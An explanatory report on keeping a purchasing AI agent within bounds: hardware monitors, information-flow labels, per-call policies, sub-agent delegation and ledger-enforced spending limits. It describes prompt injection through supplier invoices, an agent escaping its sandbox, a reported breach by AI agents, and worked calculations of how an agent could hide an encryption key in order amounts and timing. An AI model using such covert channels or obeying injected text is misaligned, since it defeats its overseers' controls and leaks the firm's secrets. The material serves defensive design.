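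Sentry and Airlock also differ in whom they keep out. NVIDIA presents the DPU as a place for cloud companies to run their own trusted software. If the cloud company runs the proxy that decrypts the agent's traffic, it can read the invoices the agent sends. Sentry therefore suits a firm that owns its servers or trusts its cloud company, while Airlock is meant for a firm that rents servers from a cloud company it doesn't trust. Putting the agent into a confidential VM would hide its memory from the cloud company but might also prevent Sentry from checking that memory. *RealmEye* (2026) describes the same conflict on Arm CCA, where the hypervisor cannot read a confidential VM's memory or registers and so cannot inspect it in the usual way.

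Abdollahi and colleagues consider moving Airlock's monitor to a DPU as future work. This would be safe only if the agent's VM attested the DPU, the connection between them was protected, and the agent had no other path out.

The evidence that Sentry works comes almost entirely from NVIDIA. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the company's claims that Sentry can isolate and stop an agent within milliseconds and lets a system run up to 20% more agents. Even if Sentry can act within milliseconds, an order is a short message and could leave before the quarantine begins, unless a rule blocks it first. According to Digital Trends, NVIDIA also told Reuters that its system could have prevented the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but nobody has published a reconstruction that would test this claim.

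NVIDIA reported an adversarial experiment, but it tested OpenShell, not Sentry. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* says that agents spent twelve sessions trying to gain write access to a protected code repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal, which OpenShell then rejected. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that watches them, and that it is an open question whether Sentry can reliably recognise unwanted behaviour.

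## Limiting what an agent does with data it may read

Suppose the purchasing agent reads an invoice from supplier A, then orders toner from supplier B and copies A's prices into the order's notes field. B now has a rival's prices, although the agent has broken no file or network rule. Airlock would also let the order through.

The firm needs a rule about where the contents of a file may go once the agent has read them. Information-flow control enforces such rules by attaching labels to data, carrying those labels over to whatever the agent derives from the data, and checking them before an action takes effect.

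### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels for each piece of data. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an outsider could have tampered with it. An invoice from A has the readers {firm, A} and is untrusted because A, an outsider, wrote it. The firm's instructions to the agent are trusted.

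Data derived from several sources takes the stricter label of each kind. It is untrusted if any source is, and its readers are only those who may read every source. If the agent compares A's prices with B's, the readers of the comparison are

{firm, A} ∩ {firm, B} = {firm}

and neither supplier may see it.

Language models make this harder because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input influenced a reply. Costa and colleagues therefore give each reply the combined label of everything the model has read. The four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined each put all their text into one context. In such an agent, a single untrusted invoice makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted under this rule.

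Two checks then use the labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as placing an order, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. It may send data out only if every recipient is among the data's readers. The second check blocks the order to B because B is not a reader of A's prices. Without the first check, a malicious invoice could still trigger orders whose contents B may see.

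### Noninterference and declassification

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise meaning to the idea that no information flows from one party to another. Let w be a sequence of commands from all the users of a system, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after it. Let w∖G be the same sequence with every command by the group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with u if, for every possible w,

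out(w, u) = out(w∖G, u)

If the firm's system had this property, with A as the group and B as the observer, B would receive the same orders whether or not A had ever sent an invoice. More generally, changing the secret must not change what the observer sees. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, credits this definition with giving military security policies a formal basis.

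Noninterference is much stricter than a ban on copying. Suppose the agent buys toner from B only when A charges more than $80. Every order then tells B something about A's price, although no field of the order contains it. (Because the definition compares what happens in different runs, a monitor that watches one run cannot check it.)

The firm installed the agent to compare prices, so the firm cannot have noninterference between its suppliers. It has to deliberately release some information derived from the invoices, which is called declassification. It might release only the chosen supplier, the item and the quantity. Goguen and Meseguer's framework allows this because their relation need not be transitive. A policy can let invoices influence a small release component, and let that component influence B, while forbidding invoices from influencing B by any other route.

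Declassification, which releases data to someone outside its list of permitted readers, is safe only if an attacker cannot trigger it. Costa and colleagues' policies can allow such a release, but only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context, so text in an invoice can't cause one.

Their system, Fides, enforces explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. It stops the agent from sending secret data directly to someone who may not read it, but an observer can still infer something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Fides would allow the toner order. Costa and colleagues accept this because, once the agent had used a tool that may read secrets, noninterference would in effect forbid any tool that writes where outsiders can see. Their model also leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

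### Planning without reading the invoice

If one invoice makes the whole context untrusted, an agent with these checks can't order anything after reading its mail. CaMeL and Fides, both from 2025, avoid this by splitting the work between two models. A planner chooses the tool calls, and a quarantined model with no tools reads untrusted text. The system stores untrusted text in variables, which the planner can pass to a tool by name without seeing their contents.

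In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner turns the user's trusted request into a program. The system then runs that program and checks the labels on the data before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) states that the plan cannot depend on what the tools return. This works for "send this month's invoice totals to the accountant", but not for "read the invoice and reorder whatever has run out", because the planner needs information from the invoice to plan the order.

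Fides lets the planner learn a limited amount. For the purchasing agent, the steps might be:

1. The planner opens the invoice. Fides puts the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the invoice reports an item as out of stock, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is a yes-or-no value, so it carries at most one bit. The firm's policy can accept that.
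4. The quarantined model extracts the item number and quantity into a second variable.
5. The planner places an order using the second variable, after the policy engine has checked its labels.

A malicious invoice can still falsify the answer or the quantity, but it cannot give the planner new instructions. The planner may also read a variable in full, but after that its context is untrusted and it is allowed fewer actions.

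Both designs assume that the planner and the tools are trustworthy and that only the data is malicious. This assumption suits a firm worried about harmful text in its suppliers' invoices, but it is less suitable if the firm also distrusts the company that wrote the agent, because a malicious planner could attach the wrong labels or choose orders that encode a message.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

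Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. By the researchers' own count, with GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against Fides. With the policy checks off, 21 succeeded against Fides, so hiding text in variables is not enough if the planner is free to open them.

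The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The result of zero therefore shows that the enforcement works when the fields are labeled correctly. A firm has to decide for itself which fields an outsider could write to, and it has no list of future attacks.

The checks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

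| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides, with labels and checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion fell from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for Fides. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the checks forbid. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on data the agent had to look up, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Purchasing tasks probably resemble banking tasks. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

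Kolluri and colleagues, who work at Microsoft like the Fides team, published newer figures in February 2026. They argue that the usual comparison with an unprotected agent is unfair because real agents commonly ask a person before each consequential action, so the unprotected agent's score assumes unlimited human help. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no human approvals, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, Fides 50.1% and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. With approvals allowed, the ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, while Fides needed 18.8.

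Prudentia builds on Fides but tells the planner the policies and labels, so the planner can avoid calls that would fail the checks. It can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data, which then counts as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person answers one question instead of ten. With o4-mini, this roughly halved the number of approvals, from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

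Endorsement seems risky for invoices. A clerk who overlooks a hidden instruction has endorsed it, and the agent may then act on it repeatedly without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues' measure can't capture this risk, because they ran the tasks without attacks and assumed that the person would approve.

### Rules on the arguments of a tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the arguments of each tool call instead of using labels. Each rule applies to one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. The firm could allow "place order" only when the supplier is one of the three on its list, the amount is at most $500 and the notes field is empty. Rules that forbid take precedence over rules that allow, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

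The empty-notes condition stops the leak to B without tracking any data. It also stops the agent from writing "deliver to the back door", which a label check could have allowed. The conditions apply to one call at a time, so the firm still needs its ordering service to keep the daily total.

A firm can't write rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts a policy from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. The revision may follow the agent's reading of a hostile invoice. Progent therefore compares the two policies before it adopts the new one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. An automated solver checks whether

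A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

A new policy takes effect automatically if it allows no calls that the current policy forbids. Otherwise, it needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if an attacker has fooled the model that writes the policies.

Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second, ASB, with little or no loss of completed tasks. But Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The figures therefore measure how well a language model writes policies and don't depend on the solver's guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so these reviews need not take long.

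*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent does not address attacks on an agent's text output and that its guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Shi and colleagues also concede that an attacker may persuade a purchasing agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones, since every resulting order obeys the rules.

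### Passing authority to a sub-agent

An agent may start a second agent for part of a job, for instance to compare toner prices. The sub-agent should never be able to do more than the agent that started it, or the first agent could escape its own limits by delegating. Progent's test expresses this directly if the parent's policy takes the place of the old one:

A(P_child) ⊆ A(P_parent)

Shi and colleagues apply the test to policy updates. For multi-agent systems, they propose either one policy covering the whole group or a separate policy for each agent.

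Progent can also rank policies, so that a company-wide policy decides first and a task's own policy decides whatever the first leaves open. On its own, the company-wide policy blocks every call it has no rule for, but in the combination the task's policy can allow such a call. Shi and colleagues therefore contradict their own definitions when they state that the combination never allows more than the company-wide policy alone. Only the company-wide policy's explicit prohibitions are certain to still apply. For sub-agents it is safer to check each call against both policies and allow it only if both do.

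Even that doesn't limit total spending. If the purchasing agent may spend $500 a day and gives each of three sub-agents the same rule, every policy passes the test, yet the four agents together could spend $2,000 a day. They need either individual limits that add up to $500 or one shared counter.

The sub-agent's answer needs a label too. If the sub-agent read an invoice, its answer is untrusted and has the same permitted readers as the invoice. Otherwise the parent could remove a label by delegating the reading to a sub-agent.

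### Ryoan and programs that may be hostile

Unlike CaMeL and Fides, *Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the program itself may try to leak the data. It considers services such as genetic testing, where a company might pass its customers' data to another company's machine-learning service. The customers and companies do not trust one another's code or computers.

Ryoan runs each untrusted program, or module, in a sandbox inside an Intel SGX enclave. The user decides which modules may send data to which others, and uses attestation to check that Ryoan has connected them that way before supplying any secrets.

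Ryoan lets a module set itself up freely before the secret data arrives. After that, the module processes its input once and can't read or write permanent storage, and Ryoan clears its memory before the next request. Ryoan handles most system calls inside the enclave, because a module could otherwise leak secrets to the operating system through the number and size of its reads. The size of the output is a fixed function of the size of the input, so an observer who sees only encrypted traffic learns nothing new from the output's length.

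Ryoan does not fix the running time in the same way. Hunt and colleagues claim only to limit leaks through execution time to one signal per request. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 finishing times, each request can leak ten bits. They do not address leaks through caches, page tables and the memory bus, and they assume that SGX itself is secure.

The whole purchasing agent could not run under these rules, because it keeps a memory and contacts services while it works, but the part that reads invoices could. The firm could give each invoice to a fresh copy of the software company's reader, which returns a form of fixed length and then loses its memory. The firm's own planner would decide what to do with the form. The reader might put false figures on the form, but it couldn't contact anyone or carry information from one invoice to the next.

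### How much a permitted order can carry

Anything the firm deliberately releases can also carry a hidden message. A choice among k permitted actions carries at most log₂ k bits. A 200-character notes field, with 95 possible characters per position, can hold about 1,314 bits, enough for ten 128-bit encryption keys in a single order.

With the notes field empty, the amount still remains. The earlier figure of 17 bits per order included the choice among three suppliers. The amount alone, in whole cents up to $500, carries

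log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits

and nine orders can carry 140 bits, enough for a 128-bit key. Suppose supplier B colludes with the cloud company that stores the firm's encrypted invoices. If the agent sends B the decryption key in this way, the two of them can read the whole archive, although the agent has never sent B a single line of it.

The daily limit spreads nine such orders over nine days, but ten smaller orders can carry the key in one day without exceeding the limit. Each sequence of ten amounts that add up to no more than $500 corresponds to ten different running totals between 1 and 50,000 cents. There are C(50,000, 10), or about 2¹³⁴, ways to choose those totals, which is enough to encode the key.

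The firm's small ordering service hardly changes this. If B's catalogue lists 1,000 items at $25 or less and the agent may order up to 20 of any one of them, it has 20,000 choices per order, which is 14.3 bits. The agent can still send the key in nine orders.

These are upper limits because they assume that B receives every order and knows the code, and that the agent can make any choice regardless of what the firm needs. An agent that also had to keep enough stationery in stock would send less information.

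### What it costs to close the channel

The firm can lower these figures by giving the agent fewer ways to vary an order. The table assumes that nothing else about the order varies.

| What the agent may choose | Choices per order | Bits per order | Orders needed to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount in whole cents up to $500 | 50,000 | 15.6 | 9 |
| Multiples of $10 | 50 | 5.6 | 23 |
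| Multiples of $100 | 5 | 2.3 | 56 |
| One of four standard baskets from one of three suppliers | 12 | 3.6 | 36 |

*Rounding* is awkward because goods seldom cost a round number. The firm could pay the next multiple of $10 and let the supplier hold the difference as credit, which would grow by about $5 per order. Rounding would achieve nothing if the agent could still choose freely among 1,000 items, since B sees the items as well as the payment.

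*A fixed schedule* limits what the agent can signal through the timing of its orders. If it may order at any minute of an eight-hour day, its choice of minute can convey up to log₂ 480, or 8.9 bits. Allowing only one order a day, at five o'clock, removes that choice, but the firm may have to wait a day for something urgent. The agent can still signal by skipping a day's order, unless the firm buys something every day whether it needs it or not.

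Limiting the agent's choices seems to be the most practical remedy. With the twelve standard baskets, a daily schedule and the option of ordering nothing, the agent has 13 choices a day, or 3.7 bits, so it can send 26 bits a week. If the firm changes its invoice key every week, B learns too little of each key to use it, because 2¹⁰² possibilities remain.

Short secrets are much harder to protect. A's quote, rounded to the nearest dollar and up to $1,000, takes only ten bits, which the agent could send in three days even under these rules. The firm could prevent this only by choosing the order with a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the invoices, but then it would have no use for an agent that reads them.

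For most firms, emptying the notes field is probably worthwhile, because it cuts the channel from over 1,300 bits to about 16 and they lose only the occasional delivery instruction. Cutting it further, to 4 bits, means giving up the freedom to buy what they need on the day they need it. That makes sense only if the agent can read something a supplier would go to this much trouble to get.

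## How a rollup enforces rules on what an agent writes

To apply the $500 daily limit, the firm's small ordering service keeps a running total, which neither OpenShell's rules nor Progent's can do. But the service runs on the firm's premises, so the insurer has to trust the firm to report the total correctly. A rollup can keep the total on a ledger that outsiders can check and that neither the agent nor the firm can rewrite.

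### Writing the limit into the ledger

A rollup executes transactions off a blockchain, here called the base chain, and posts the results there. Its rules form a transition function F, a program that takes the ledger's old state S and an ordered batch of transactions T and computes the new state:

S′ = F(S, T)

F must be deterministic, so that everyone who runs it on the same S and T gets the same S′.

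Suppose the firm puts $5,000 on a rollup in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to be worth a dollar each, and its three suppliers accept payment there. The agent gets a key that can sign payments from this balance. When the agent asks to pay x dollars to payee p at time t, F checks the signature and the balance, and then three preconditions:

- p ∈ L, where L is the list of approved suppliers
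- d + x ≤ 500, where d is the amount already spent today
- t < e, where e is the time at which the agent's permission expires

If all three hold, F moves the money and adds x to d. Otherwise it leaves the balances and d unchanged. On a day when the agent makes three requests, F does the following:

| Time | Request | d + x | What F does | d afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $300 to supplier A | $300 | Pays | $300 |
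| 11:00 | $250 to supplier B | $550 | Refuses | $300 |
| 15:00 | $200 to supplier B | $500 | Pays | $500 |

F would reject the second payment even if the agent had escaped its sandbox and taken over the whole machine. A thief with the agent's key would face the same limits.

Because F handles transactions in order, two $300 payments submitted at the same moment can't both succeed. This ordering also gives sub-agents the shared counter they need, as long as they all spend from one account. The agent could still spend $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but F would have to store the time of each recent payment.

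An agent can use order amounts as a covert channel by hiding a message in the cents. Most rollups publish their transactions, so the message can reach anyone who reads the ledger, not just the supplier the agent pays.

### State roots and published data

A rollup may hold millions of accounts, too many to copy onto the base chain after every batch, so it posts a state root instead. It computes the root by hashing the ledger's entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes the root. If the ledger has 2²⁰ entries, or about a million, the firm can prove that the root includes a particular entry by supplying that entry and 20 hashes. The insurer could use such a proof to check the agent's total for the day without downloading the ledger.

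Two jobs matter for security. A sequencer decides the order of the transactions, and a proposer posts the new root. One company often does both.

The transactions must also be public, a requirement called data availability. If the proposer posts a root but withholds the batch, nobody else can check the root by running F on the batch. Even with a proof that the root is correct, the firm might lack the hashes it needs to show what it owns. Rollups therefore publish their batches on the base chain or on a separate data service.

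The base chain still has to know that the posted root is the one F produces, without running F itself.

### Validity proofs

In the first solution, a prover runs F on the batch and produces a short validity proof. A contract on the base chain receives the old root, the new root, a hash of the batch and the proof, and accepts the new root only if the proof passes its check. Nobody should be able to produce a valid proof for a root in which supplier B received the $250. (People often call these zero-knowledge or ZK proofs, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that the term is often misapplied to proofs that are merely short. The firm shouldn't assume that they hide its payments.)

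Proving used to be too slow for everyday use. According to Ethproofs (2025), a site that tracks proofs of Ethereum's blocks, the average time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes 44 seconds in January 2025 to 15.9 seconds in December, and the average cost fell from $1.69 to under four cents. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (Sun, July 2026) reports an average of 5.0 seconds on four graphics cards and 2.4 seconds on 16. These are the developer's own figures for a preview release not meant for production. The production version took 3.9 seconds on 16 cards, well within the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks.

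A proof system can be fast and still let someone forge proofs. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, a post for the Ethereum Foundation, warns that the security of many of these systems depends on unproven mathematical conjectures, and that researchers have recently disproved some of them. A system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80. Since each bit doubles the work of an attack, forging a proof would then take about a millionth of the expected effort. The Foundation set a target of 100 provable bits for May 2026 and 128 for the end of the year, and Sun claims 100.

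An attacker who could forge a proof could bypass every rule in F. The base chain would accept a root that assigned the firm's $5,000 to someone else, even if F would have rejected the payment. The trusted computing base for the spending limit therefore includes the contract that checks proofs and the prover's mathematics.

### Fraud proofs and the bisection game

An optimistic rollup accepts a root without proof unless somebody disputes it within a set period called the dispute window. If a dishonest proposer posts a root in which supplier B received the refused $250, the firm runs F on the published batch, gets a different root and becomes a challenger. Each side puts down a deposit, called a bond, and the loser forfeits theirs.

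The base chain can't afford to run the whole batch, so the two sides play a bisection game to find the point where they part ways:

1. They agree on the starting state and on the number of processor steps, say N, but disagree about the final state.
2. Each side commits to a hash of the machine's state after N/2 steps.
3. If the two hashes match, the error lies in the second half. If they differ, it lies in the first half.
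4. The sides repeat this on the half that contains the error.

After k rounds, N/2ᵏ of the N steps remain in dispute, so it takes 40 rounds to narrow a run of 2⁴⁰ steps (about 1.1 trillion) to one. In this dispute, the last step might be the comparison of 550 with 500. The contract on the base chain executes that step itself and rejects the root because the proposer's result is wrong.

The number of moves in practice depends on the design. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, a post by the rollup-monitoring group L2BEAT, gives a figure of about 70 for Arbitrum, a large optimistic rollup, with each side making half. One commenter on the post calculated that players could settle a dispute over 2⁹⁶ steps in eight moves by committing to 4,095 intermediate states at a time.

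One honest challenger is enough, even if all the others are lazy or corrupt. But that challenger must have the data, notice the error, afford the bond and get every move onto the base chain before its time runs out.

### How long the dispute window has to be

L2BEAT explains that the usual seven-day window allows for an attack in which a majority of the base chain's validators, the computers that agree on its blocks, refuse to include the challenger's moves. It assumes one day to detect the censorship, five to agree on and install software that removes those validators, and one to play the game. Each side has its own clock, which runs only on its turn, as in chess. Attackers could use up the honest side's seven days by delaying each of its 35 moves by about five hours.

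L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* later lowered the minimum challenge window to five days for rollups in the middle of its three maturity grades and kept it at seven for the top grade. The shorter window no longer covers a hostile majority. It allows four days for network failures and one for an attacker who bribes block producers to leave out a transaction. The attacker has to match the challenger's fee in every block, and Ethereum makes about 7,200 blocks a day, so a challenger who offers $14 million forces the attacker to spend about $100 billion over that day. Nobody would offer $14 million to protect one firm's $5,000, but a false root usually threatens everyone on the rollup.

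*BoLD* gives Arbitrum's current challenge window as 6.4 days. According to L2BEAT, the window is shorter than seven days because it was set in blocks on the assumption that each takes 13 seconds, when each takes 12.

Base, a rollup developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, combines both kinds of proof with trusted hardware. Base explains that a program in an AWS Nitro Enclave normally re-executes the transactions and signs the resulting root. Anyone who finds an error can dispute the root with a validity proof and collect the bond, without a long bisection game. A broken enclave does no lasting harm if someone responds in time. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* gives the dispute window as five days for a root with one proof and one day for a root with both. Base says the one-day option is rare because validity proofs are expensive. Even so, Optimism (2026), whose software many other rollups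 use, plans to make them standard.

The window delays withdrawals to the base chain but not payments within the rollup. A supplier that receives $300 from the agent can spend it elsewhere on the rollup almost immediately. To move the money to the base chain, the supplier must either wait for the window to end or pay an intermediary to advance the money.

### Whether anyone will bother to challenge

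Honest challengers have costs even when every root is correct, because they must recompute each one. The bond that a dishonest proposer forfeits is supposed to reward them, but *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) shows that the proposer can take most of this reward back.

Let D be the proposer's deposit and α the share of it that goes to the winning challenger. Suppose the proposer also controls a challenger account. When an honest party disputes the false root, the proposer starts a second dispute from that account and loses to it first. The money goes from one of the proposer's pockets to the other, and the attempt costs only

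(1 − α)D

plus fees. If α is 1, as it nearly is on most rollups according to Lee, the proposer loses almost nothing and the honest challenger earns nothing.

A proposer without such an account could auction the right to win the dispute. Bidders would offer nearly the whole reward, since the alternative is to get none of it. If n bidders value the reward slightly differently, within a range of μ dollars, Lee calculates an expected loss for the proposer of

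(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1)

With D = $10,000, α = 1, μ = $100 and nine bidders, the proposer loses $20 and the winning bidder gains $10 on average, before the cost of taking part.

Lee concludes that challengers will join if taking part costs less than the winner's gain, here $10. This seems too optimistic, because a bidder has only a one-in-nine chance of winning, which makes the expected gain $1.11. Fewer challengers would bid than Lee suggests, but that hardly hurts the proposer, who would lose only about $67 with two bidders.

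The false root still fails in all these cases. But if attempts become cheap to repeat and honest challengers lose money on each one, they may eventually stop watching, and a false root could get through. Base gives a related reason for abandoning its earlier system: an attacker might post more false roots than challengers could afford to dispute.

Lee proposes two remedies. The rollup could hold the reward until every dispute about a root has ended, then pay whoever challenged first. This removes the advantage of finishing first, but others might see an honest challenge waiting to enter a block and get their own included first. Alternatively, challengers could submit a hash of their decision and reveal it later, which stops others from copying them but requires extra transactions on the base chain. A low α also punishes the proposer, but reduces the honest challenger's reward. Arbitrum guarantees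 the winner only 1%, though its governing body can award more.

The firm has a simpler reason to challenge a false root, because it could lose its own money. The firm or its insurer could run a challenger without expecting any reward. Both would then have much better grounds for trusting the limit than if they relied on a stranger hoping to earn $1.11.

### Upgrade keys and the sequencer

F is software, and somebody can usually change it. Even a perfect proof system shows only that the ledger followed whichever version of F was in force. L2BEAT considers a security council, a small group that can upgrade a rollup instantly, a more likely threat than a hostile majority of validators. Such powers exist so that people can fix bugs quickly. Optimism's *Protocol Upgrade #7*, for example, lets a role called the Guardian cancel disputes, or change which type of dispute counts, if the proof system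 fails. Someone who stole the Guardian's key could presumably cancel correct results too.

The firm's own settings raise the same problem on a smaller scale. If the agent's key can add a supplier to L or raise the $500 limit, the agent has authority over the whole $5,000. The firm should keep a separate key for these changes on a machine the agent can't reach. It could also delay each change by a day so someone has time to notice it.

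The sequencer can't forge the agent's signature, but it can delay a transaction or leave it out. Users can usually force a transaction in through the base chain, though not immediately. L2BEAT notes that, before a change to its software, Arbitrum's sequencer could hold one back for up to 24 hours. A delay would matter most when the firm is trying to cancel the agent's key, since the cancellation is itself a transaction. If the firm discovered a hijacking at noon and the sequencer delayed the cancellation until noon the next day, the agent could spend up to $500 on each day. A short expiry time e is safer than relying on cancellation because it takes effect without a further transaction. The firm could set the key to expire at the end of each day and renew it every morning.

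A sequencer can also fail by accident. The Block's *Base delays Beryl hard fork over B20 registry timing issue* reports that Base stopped producing blocks for about two hours on June 25, 2026, after an invalid block entered its sequencing system. The agent couldn't have bought anything during that time, so it couldn't have overspent.

### What the ledger can't refuse

A rollup can block only writes to its own ledger. If the agent reads /payroll, no transaction takes place, so F has nothing to check. If the agent emails the invoices to a competitor, no later change to the ledger can undo that. The rollup's rules could require the agent to record each email before sending it, but the agent could still send an unrecorded email unless a reference monitor outside the rollup stopped it.

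The spending limit also covers only the money on the ledger. An agent that holds the firm's credit card can spend as much as the card allows. Complete mediation requires the firm to take away the agent's every other means of payment, including the ordering company's option to buy now and pay by invoice.

F also can't check facts about the outside world, such as whether the toner has arrived. A signed delivery notice would show only that the courier sent it. Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle, a service that brings outside data onto a ledger, can show that a weather report came from a particular website but not that it rained. Evidence about what an agent did away from the ledger has to come from other systems.

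### When a smart contract or a bank account would do

The firm doesn't need its own rollup, because an ordinary smart contract on an existing rollup or on the base chain can hold the $5,000 and check the same three preconditions. On a rollup, F runs the contract's code, so the same proofs protect it. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), which argues for a rollup designed for agents, concedes that smart accounts and temporary signing keys already let software act within delegated limits. A custom F makes sense only if every account must obey the same rules, or if the transactions are too many or too complex for contracts to handle cheaply.

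A bank account may do just as well, since a company card with a daily limit and a list of permitted merchants would also refuse the $250 payment. The firm has to trust the bank, but the bank has no obvious reason to help the agent overspend, and its statements would probably satisfy the insurer. Banks can also reverse some mistaken payments, whereas a ledger is designed to prevent reversals. Allen and colleagues, most of whom belong to a blockchain research group, find that advocates have not yet rigorously shown that cryptocurrency payments serve agents better than centralised ones.

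The ledger has an advantage when the parties share no bank or court they all trust, or when outsiders need to check the limit without permission. It may also suit payments of a fraction of a cent. A firm that buys stationery from three known suppliers is in none of these situations, so a bank account is probably better.

### AGNT2, a rollup with typed transactions

Ruan and Zhang's proposal, from April 2026, is for agents that hire services from strangers. Its ledger accepts only a few types of transaction. Suppose the purchasing agent hires a translation service for $2:

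1. The agent submits an INVOKE transaction that names the service. F checks the format, the signature, the payment and whether the service offers what the agent wants. It then locks the $2.
2. The service translates the invoice off the ledger and submits a RESPOND transaction, which contains a hash of the result and identifies the request it answers.
3. F releases the $2 to the service and updates its reputation. If no response arrives before the deadline, F records a timeout instead.

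A COMPOSE transaction groups several requests so that all of them succeed or none does. Ruan and Zhang's list of checks doesn't include a daily limit, so the firm would have to add its three preconditions.

F can verify that the service responded before it was paid, but not that the translation is any good. A challenger can check an output by rerunning the service only if the service always gives the same output for the same input, and most uses of language models don't. Checking that a particular model produced an output is a separate problem. A service that returns nonsense can therefore collect its $2, and only the risk to its reputation discourages this.

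AGNT2 gives challengers one hour to dispute a false root and four hours for disputes over private payment channels. Ruan and Zhang estimate that a challenger needs at most 12 minutes, including about seven to fetch data and prepare the proof. An hour is therefore ample on a normal day, but it leaves very little margin if block producers censor the challenger. If they did so in 99% of Ethereum's blocks, the challenger would need three hours to get one transaction through with 99.99% certainty, according to L2BEAT's method. After seven minutes of preparation, the challenger would have 53 minutes left, or about 265 blocks. The chance of missing all of them, which would let the false root stand, is 0.99²⁶⁵, or 7%.

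Ruan and Zhang have not prototyped most of the system, including the main execution layer, the distributed sequencer and the program that would settle disputes. They have not proved that their method of running transactions in parallel always gives the right state, and they leave the incentives for later work. Their target of 300,000 to 500,000 transactions per second is an estimate. At 500,000, the ledger would publish about 1 gigabyte of data per second, roughly 100 times what EigenDA, one of the services it might use, can sustain.

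The parallel method may also matter less than its simulations suggest. It ran 39.7 times as fast as one-at-a-time processing on 10,000 artificial transactions. But in recordings of three real agent programs, parallelism was twofold at best, and one program had none because every step depended on the one before.

Ruan and Zhang built an escrow contract that pays either every agent in a group or none of them, and it passed all 16 of their tests. It would cost about $1.02 for one agent and $3.29 for ten at the fees they assumed. But this is an ordinary smart contract running on a local test chain, so the best-supported part of AGNT2 doesn't need a new rollup.

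### ERC-8354 and private policies

Anyone can read the rules in a public contract, so a supplier that sees the firm's $500 limit knows how high it can quote. *ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026), a draft Ethereum standard from July, proposes a way to enforce a policy without publishing it. The draft compares this to a company expense card, where the bank checks each purchase against fraud rules that neither the cardholder nor the shop can see.

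The policy domain, the party that maintains the policy, first publishes a hash of it. When the agent wants to make a payment, the domain runs a fixed interpreter on the private policy and the proposed payment. It then issues a verdict, allow or deny, with a proof that the interpreter reached that verdict under the policy matching the published hash.

A contract called the guard controls the money. It hashes the payment it is about to make and compares the result with the hash in the verdict, so the agent can't get approval for $50 and spend $500. The guard also confirms that:

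- the domain is still active and the verdict is "allow"
- the agent's identity exists, if the domain names a register of agents
- the right party is submitting the verdict, which has not expired and which nobody has used before
- the policy is the current one or a recently replaced one
- the proof is valid

The interpreter stays the same when the rules change, because it reads the policy as data. If the domain compiled each policy into its own proof program, every change would require new verification software on every chain. Each proof takes more computation with a fixed interpreter, but the domain does that extra work.

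A valid verdict shows that the domain applied its policy, not that the policy is sensible. Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that a domain whose only rule is "always allow" also produces valid proofs. The domain can also replace the interpreter and so change what every later verdict means, which gives the firm another upgrade key to watch. The draft lets the domain show its policy privately to an auditor, who can confirm that it matches the hash in force at the time. Without that option, an agent that receives a refusal cannot tell a strict rule from a mistake.

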